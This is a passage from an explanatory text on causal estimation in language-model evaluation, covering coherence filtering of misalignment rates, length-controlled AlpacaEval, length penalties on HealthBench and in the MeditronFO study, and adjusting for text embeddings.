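| Bounds from the arm totals | 0 to 20 points | Effect on the always-coherent group | Often too wide to settle anything |
| Separate shares | Misaligned 10% → 10%, incoherent 0% → 50% | Total effect on each outcome | No single number for ranking models |

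Removing the coherence requirement would make matters worse. According to the persona study, a judge looking for harmful views may give gibberish a low alignment score because the text doesn't reject harm. If the judge did this for 20 of the 50 incoherent answers in the example, the steered model's misalignment rate would appear to be 30%. The requirement is therefore worth keeping in the definition of a misaligned answer, but incoherent answers still belong in the denominator.

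For most studies, the best main result is the joint rate, reported with the share of incoherent answers. Both are needed because a vector that garbled every answer would have a joint rate of zero. The joint rate also can't be used to distinguish Case A from Case B above, in which ten answers became misaligned while ten others stopped being coherent. A researcher who has the individual answers can tell the cases apart by comparing answers to the same questions in both arms.

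The filtered rate is the right one when the filter is part of the product. Suppose a company's software detects gibberish and asks the model again until it gets a coherent answer. In the random-sampling version of the example, users of the original model would receive misaligned answers 10% of the time, and users of the steered model 20%. Steering would double users' exposure to misaligned answers, because the software replaces half of the steered model's answers and never replaces a misaligned one. The estimand is then the combined effect of steering and retrying.

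Refusals and cut-off answers need their own categories because they have different consequences. A refusal may be exactly what the developer wants on a dangerous question but a failure on a harmless one. The best remedy for cut-off answers is to rerun both arms with a higher token limit. For the remaining answers, a table that counts every combination of original and modified outcome, like the one for Cases A and B, lets readers calculate any of the rates.

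## Holding response length or other text features fixed

Adjusting for an answer's length conditions on something the intervention changed, as dropping incoherent answers does. Researchers often adjust for length on purpose, because they want to measure only the part of the effect that doesn't come from the change in length.

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model, its answers become both more accurate and longer, and the judge favours long answers whatever they contain. To measure the gain in accuracy alone, the company needs the controlled direct effect, the average difference between the arms if every answer had the same length ℓ:

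CDE(ℓ) = E[Y(1, ℓ) − Y(0, ℓ)],

where Y(1, ℓ) is the score with fine-tuning at length ℓ and Y(0, ℓ) is the score without it. The result can depend on ℓ, since fine-tuning may improve long answers more than short ones.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

The best-known attempt to estimate such an effect concerns AlpacaEval, a benchmark with 805 instructions. In its 2024 version, the evaluated model and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, answered each instruction. GPT-4 Turbo also judged each pair of answers, giving the probability that the evaluated model's answer was better. The win rate was the average of these probabilities.

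Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fitted a logistic regression to the judge's preferences. With the baseline's own terms absorbed, it is

log-odds of a win = θ + φ·tanh(ΔL/s) + ψ·γ_x.

θ is the evaluated model's overall advantage. ΔL is the length of its answer minus the length of the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of these differences. The tanh function levels off at −1 and 1, so making a very long answer even longer adds little. φ is how strongly length is linked to winning. In the last term, γ_x is the difficulty of instruction x for the baseline, and ψ sets how much that difficulty matters for each model. The team estimated γ_x once from all the models and fitted the other terms to each model separately, so adding a model to the leaderboard doesn't change the older scores.

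The length-controlled win rate is the regression's prediction with ΔL set to zero:

100 · E_x[logistic(θ + ψ·γ_x)],

where the logistic function turns log-odds into a probability. For a made-up example, ignore the instruction term. The original model has θ = −0.4 and writes answers as long as the baseline's, so it wins 40% of the time. The fine-tuned model has θ = 0 and φ = 0.8, and its typical answer is longer than the baseline's by s. It wins about 65% of the time, but the prediction at equal length is 50%. The total effect of fine-tuning is 25 points and the direct effect is 10.

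To test the method, Dubois and colleagues asked several models to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. The table shows win rates in percent.

| Model | Raw: detailed | Raw: standard | Raw: concise | Controlled: detailed | Controlled: standard | Controlled: concise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 64.3 | 50.0 | 22.9 | 51.6 | 50.0 | 41.9 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 24.6 | 18.3 | 13.7 | 23.2 | 23.7 | 23.0 |
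| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 23.2 | 15.8 | 9.4 | 33.8 | 30.2 | 21.6 |
| Claude 2.1 | 24.4 | 15.7 | 9.2 | 30.3 | 25.3 | 18.2 |

The adjustment removed most of the variation for the first two models. For the older GPT-4, the range shrank only from 13.8 to 12.2 points, although it shrank by 42% in log-odds. It is hard to say how small the range should be, because when a model's answers are more concise, they also leave out content.

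The other evidence came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between answers from two anonymous models. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with the Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98 after the adjustment (p = 0.07). Arena voters see every answer at its full length, so the increase suggests that the judge rewarded length more than people did, though length may have influenced people too.

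### Common causes of length and quality

Dubois and colleagues treat length as a mediator and base their method on estimators of the controlled direct effect. As with any estimate of a direct effect, this requires that nothing unmeasured influences both an answer's length and its score.

A model that knows a subject well may write answers that are both longer and better. The regression then counts some of the benefit of knowledge as an effect of length, and setting ΔL to zero removes that part from the model's score. If a model instead rambles when it doesn't know the answer, the regression underestimates the effect of length. The term γ_x adjusts for how hard an instruction is for the baseline, but not for what the evaluated model knows. Fine-tuning can also create a common cause, for example by teaching a model to write lists, which may both lengthen an answer and appeal to the judge.

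Dubois and colleagues showed how badly this can go wrong by deliberately gaming the metric. They cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except for those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long, so each answer's length now depended on its original quality. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the regression attributed the losses to shortness and predicted a win rate of 25.9% at equal length. The published method therefore penalizes large values of φ, which reduced the predicted win rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

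### Enough short and long answers in each arm

The equal-length prediction also requires overlap, which statisticians call positivity. Each arm must contain answers of the lengths being compared, for similar prompts. If a fine-tuned model always writes far more than the baseline, there are no data near ΔL = 0. The regression still produces an estimate there, but it depends on the assumed shape of the curve, and collecting more answers of the same kind would not help.

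D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, object that AlpacaEval never checks for overlap. After they fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on answers from GPT-4 Turbo, its answers grew by 1,883 characters on average and its length-controlled win rate rose by 6.99 points. That rise seemed too high given the model's results on MixEval-Hard, a test with known correct answers. They suggest that the overlap assumption may not have held.

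The general point is right, but the evidence for this particular failure is weak. Another model in the same study gained 7.63 points while its answers grew by only 386 characters, and its best gains on two versions of MixEval-Hard (3.7 and 4.3 points) were similar to those of the model in question (2.5 and 5.1). A third model's answers grew by 12,669 characters, and its controlled win rate fell by 22.29 points, so extra length doesn't always inflate the controlled score. A histogram of ΔL for each model would show whether any answers were close to the baseline's length, which an average increase can't.

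The problem remains if we split the instructions by whether the model wrote more or less than the baseline, then average the two win rates. If one group is nearly empty, a handful of answers determines half the result. In the test with truncated answers, cheating raised the score by 40.8 points under this method, compared with 8.5 under the penalised regression.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues propose prompting each model for shorter or longer answers. This makes the models' answer lengths overlap where they didn't before. It also weakens the link between length and knowledge, because the same model answers the same question at several lengths.

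### Length control in 2026

OpenAI now uses verbosity settings in this way for HealthBench, which scores answers to health questions against criteria written by doctors. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), the company ran several of its models at different verbosity settings and estimated how many points each extra character earned. It then reports

adjusted score = raw score − c·(length − 2,000),

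with length in characters. The penalty c is 2.99 points per 500 characters for HealthBench, 3.92 for its hard subset and 1.47 for HealthBench Professional, which covers clinicians' tasks. On HealthBench Professional, GPT-5.5 Instant scored 6.9 points higher than GPT-5.3 Instant before the adjustment and 5.5 points higher after it, with answers about 490 characters longer. OpenAI publishes the raw score, the adjusted score and the average length together, so readers can try a different penalty.

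A length penalty can change which model ranks first. In the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), Claude Opus 5 leads GPT-5.6 Sol on HealthBench Professional by 67.9 to 62.4 before adjustment and trails it by 57.8 to 59.1 afterwards. The 2,000-character reference point does not affect that gap, because it cancels when one average is subtracted from the other. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) instead uses the median length of ten models' ordinary answers as its reference point. Only the penalty's slope matters when comparing two arms, as long as few scores hit a floor or ceiling.

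A slope estimated on one company's models may not suit another's. The slope also includes the value of any useful content in the extra characters, so the adjustment removes more than the grader's bias. *MDIA* (2026), which describes a diagnostic system, objects that the penalty assumes shorter answers are better. In its data, answers under 2,000 characters had the lowest average score, 0.47 out of 1, compared with 0.68 for answers of 2,000 to 3,000 characters. These answers were to different questions, so the gap isn't purely an effect of length. The developers then told the system to aim for 2,000 to 3,000 characters, and its average answer shrank from 4,383 to 2,789, which alone lowers the penalty by about 4.7 points.

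Some researchers build a length penalty into the judge. *MindEval* (2025), a test of mental health support, includes an analysis in which the judge lowers all its ratings if more than 10% of the model's turns exceed four sentences. This changes the outcome rather than adjusting for a mediator, so the estimate is a total effect on a score that penalizes long-windedness.

### Matched answers in the MeditronFO study

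In *MeditronFO*, Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six open models on medical data and compared each with its original version on 516 patient cases. All six wrote longer answers after fine-tuning. To check whether length explained their wins, the team looked separately at cases where the ratio of the two answers' word counts was between 0.8 and 1.25. The table gives the fine-tuned model's win rate in percent, with Gemma-4-31B as the judge and ties counted as half a win.

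| Original model | Median length ratio | All 516 cases | Similar length | Number of similar cases | 95% interval, similar length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-70B | 1.20 | 89.1 | 85.8 | 88 | 78.4 to 92.0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 1.27 | 73.1 | 69.8 | 217 | 64.7 to 74.9 |
| EuroLLM-22B | 2.37 | 59.0 | 45.5 | 44 | 31.8 to 59.1 |
| Apertus-8B | 2.44 | 75.3 | 59.5 | 42 | 46.4 to 73.8 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 2.55 | 82.3 | 74.0 | 50 | 62.0 to 85.0 |
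| EuroLLM-9B | 3.93 | 50.5 | 58.3 | 6 | 24.8 to 91.7 |

For Apertus-70B and Gemma-3-27B, matching on length lowers the win rate by only about three points, and the fine-tuned model still clearly wins. For Apertus-8B the rate falls by nearly 16 points, and the 42 remaining cases no longer show that fine-tuning helped. Matching leaves only six cases for EuroLLM-9B, because its fine-tuned model wrote the longer answer 99% of the time. On those six, the first judge gave a win rate of 58.3% (three and a half wins) and a second judge, Qwen3.8-27B, gave 16.7% (one win). Six cases are too few to support conclusions about the model or the judges.

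Matching by length also selects cases based on the models' outputs. In Apertus-8B's 42 cases, either the original model wrote an unusually long response or the fine-tuned version wrote an unusually short one. If the original writes longer responses to questions it can answer well, it will do better than usual on those cases even with an unbiased judge. The 16-point drop therefore can't be taken as the size of the length bias.

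Even the sign of the correlation between answer length and winning can mislead. The fine-tuned EuroLLM-9B did slightly worse when its answers were relatively longer (a correlation of −0.14). But 58 of its answers hit the token limit, and a judge may well mark down an answer that stops partway through.

The team also tested the models on HealthBench and subtracted 1.47 points per 500 characters of response length. OpenAI lists that penalty for HealthBench Professional, and lists 2.99 for HealthBench. Because the adjustment is linear, readers can recalculate the gains from the average lengths.

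| Original model | Characters added | Raw gain | Gain with penalty of 1.47 | Gain with penalty of 2.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-70B | 1,810 | +10.0 | +4.6 | about −1 |
| Apertus-8B | 3,380 | +16.1 | +6.1 | about −4 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 2,030 | +15.0 | +9.1 | about +3 |
| EuroLLM-22B | 2,301 | +3.5 | −3.3 | about −10 |
| EuroLLM-9B | 2,509 | +15.3 | +8.0 | about 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 760 | +0.8 | −1.4 | about −4 |

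Four of the six models improved significantly with the smaller penalty, but only OLMo-2-32B had an appreciable gain with the larger one. Neither penalty is known to be right here, because OpenAI estimated both on its own models and Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues used a different grader. They could estimate a suitable penalty by asking their own models for short and long answers and scoring all the answers with that grader.

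### Text embeddings as controls

Besides length, which is a single number, a researcher may want to hold everything else about a text fixed, including its topic and tone. One idea is to adjust for an embedding, a list of hundreds of numbers that a neural network computes to represent the text.

In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) explain why this fails. They steer a model to write texts with more or less of some feature, to learn how that feature affects readers. For instance, a social scientist might ask which aspects of a comment at a council meeting make it seem civil. The team measures how strongly the feature shows in the model's activations for each text, and sets T = 1 for the top fifth of texts and T = 0 for the bottom fifth. Steering also changes other aspects of the text, so an unadjusted difference in readers' ratings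 between the two groups could reflect those changes instead.

A full embedding X captures those other aspects, but it captures the feature too. Anyone who knows X can tell whether T is 0 or 1, so

P(T = 1 | X) is either 0 or 1 for every text.

Adjusting for X means comparing texts that have the same embedding but different values of T, and no such texts exist. The team's estimator has the same problem. It predicts T from the controls and uses only the residual, T − P(T = 1 | X). A full embedding predicts T perfectly, so the residual is zero and the adjustment removes the intervention itself. Overlap was thin in the MeditronFO study because of how the models happened to write, whereas here it is impossible by construction.

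The proposed remedy is residualization, which removes information about T from the embedding before using it as a control. For each number x_j in the embedding, the researcher predicts x_j from T and keeps the remainder:

x̃_j = x_j − (prediction of x_j from T).

Since T has only two values, this is roughly the same as subtracting each group's average. A simpler version removes the direction along which the text embeddings vary most. This works best when steering is effective, because that direction then holds most of the information about T.

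Feldman and colleagues prove that the remaining bias is at most 2Lδ, where δ measures how much the rest of the text still differs between the groups after adjustment, and L is the most that the expected outcome can change per unit of that difference. If L is 3 rating points and δ is 0.5, the bias is at most 3 points. The bound is useful only if δ is small, and the researcher can't observe δ directly.

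Tests of the method used 607,500 texts that three language models generated from council comments, political advertisements and Reddit posts. The outcomes were simulated, with a true average effect of 5. Raw embeddings predicted the treatment, T, almost perfectly. Replacing them with residualized embeddings substantially reduced both the bias and the typical error of the estimates across the embedding models and outcome formulas tested.

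The simulation favoured the method, however, because the team built the outcomes from the residualized embeddings, so the other features that affected the outcome had already had their link with T removed. Real readers respond to the original text. Suppose steering towards politeness raises a rating by 5 points directly and also adds 50 words, which raise it by another 5. Subtracting each group's average length leaves both groups with an average of zero, so a linear regression on T and the residualized length estimates an effect of 10 points, the same as with no adjustment. The team's estimator is more flexible than a linear regression, but it uses the same kind of controls. The simulations show that residualizing is much better than adjusting for the full embedding, but not that it removes the effect of other changes that steering makes to the average text.

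Only embeddings of the answers cause this problem. Embeddings of the prompts don't, because steering can't change the prompts.

### When length is part of the effect

Holding length fixed removes any effect that a change has through length. This makes sense if that effect is a measurement error, but often part of it is a real benefit or cost to the reader. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4's answer pasted three times in a row lost to a single copy more often than it won, while asking for a detailed answer raised the win rate. They conclude that length influences the judge mainly through the amount of information in the answer. Their measure of information also rises with word count, so the two are hard to separate, but the pasting test shows that extra characters alone are not enough to raise the win rate.

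If longer answers win partly because they contain more information that readers want, comparing answers of equal length leaves out part of a real improvement. Hu and colleagues built a version of AlpacaEval that compares each answer with a reference of similar length. Preference training still raised win rates on it, but by less than on the ordinary benchmark. The difference between the two gains may include both the judge's bias toward longer answers and the value of useful detail, and the comparison can't separate them.

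The direct effect matters in practice when a company plans to fix the length of its answers. It can then instruct both models to write at that length and compare them, which is more reliable than predicting the result from a regression. Otherwise, users will read the fine-tuned model's answers at whatever length it writes them, so the effect on them is the total effect.

The judge's raw score may be the wrong outcome for measuring how much a change helps users. Suppose fine-tuning raises the score by 18 points, 8 for better accuracy and 10 for an extra 100 words. If the extra words make answers 3 points better for users, the fine-tuned model is 11 points better for them. If the words make answers 3 points worse, it is 5 points better. The direct effect of 8 points would be the right answer only if users didn't care about the extra words. To account for users' preferences, the researcher can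 ask them to rate answers of different lengths, correct the judge's score to match, and report the total effect on the corrected score.
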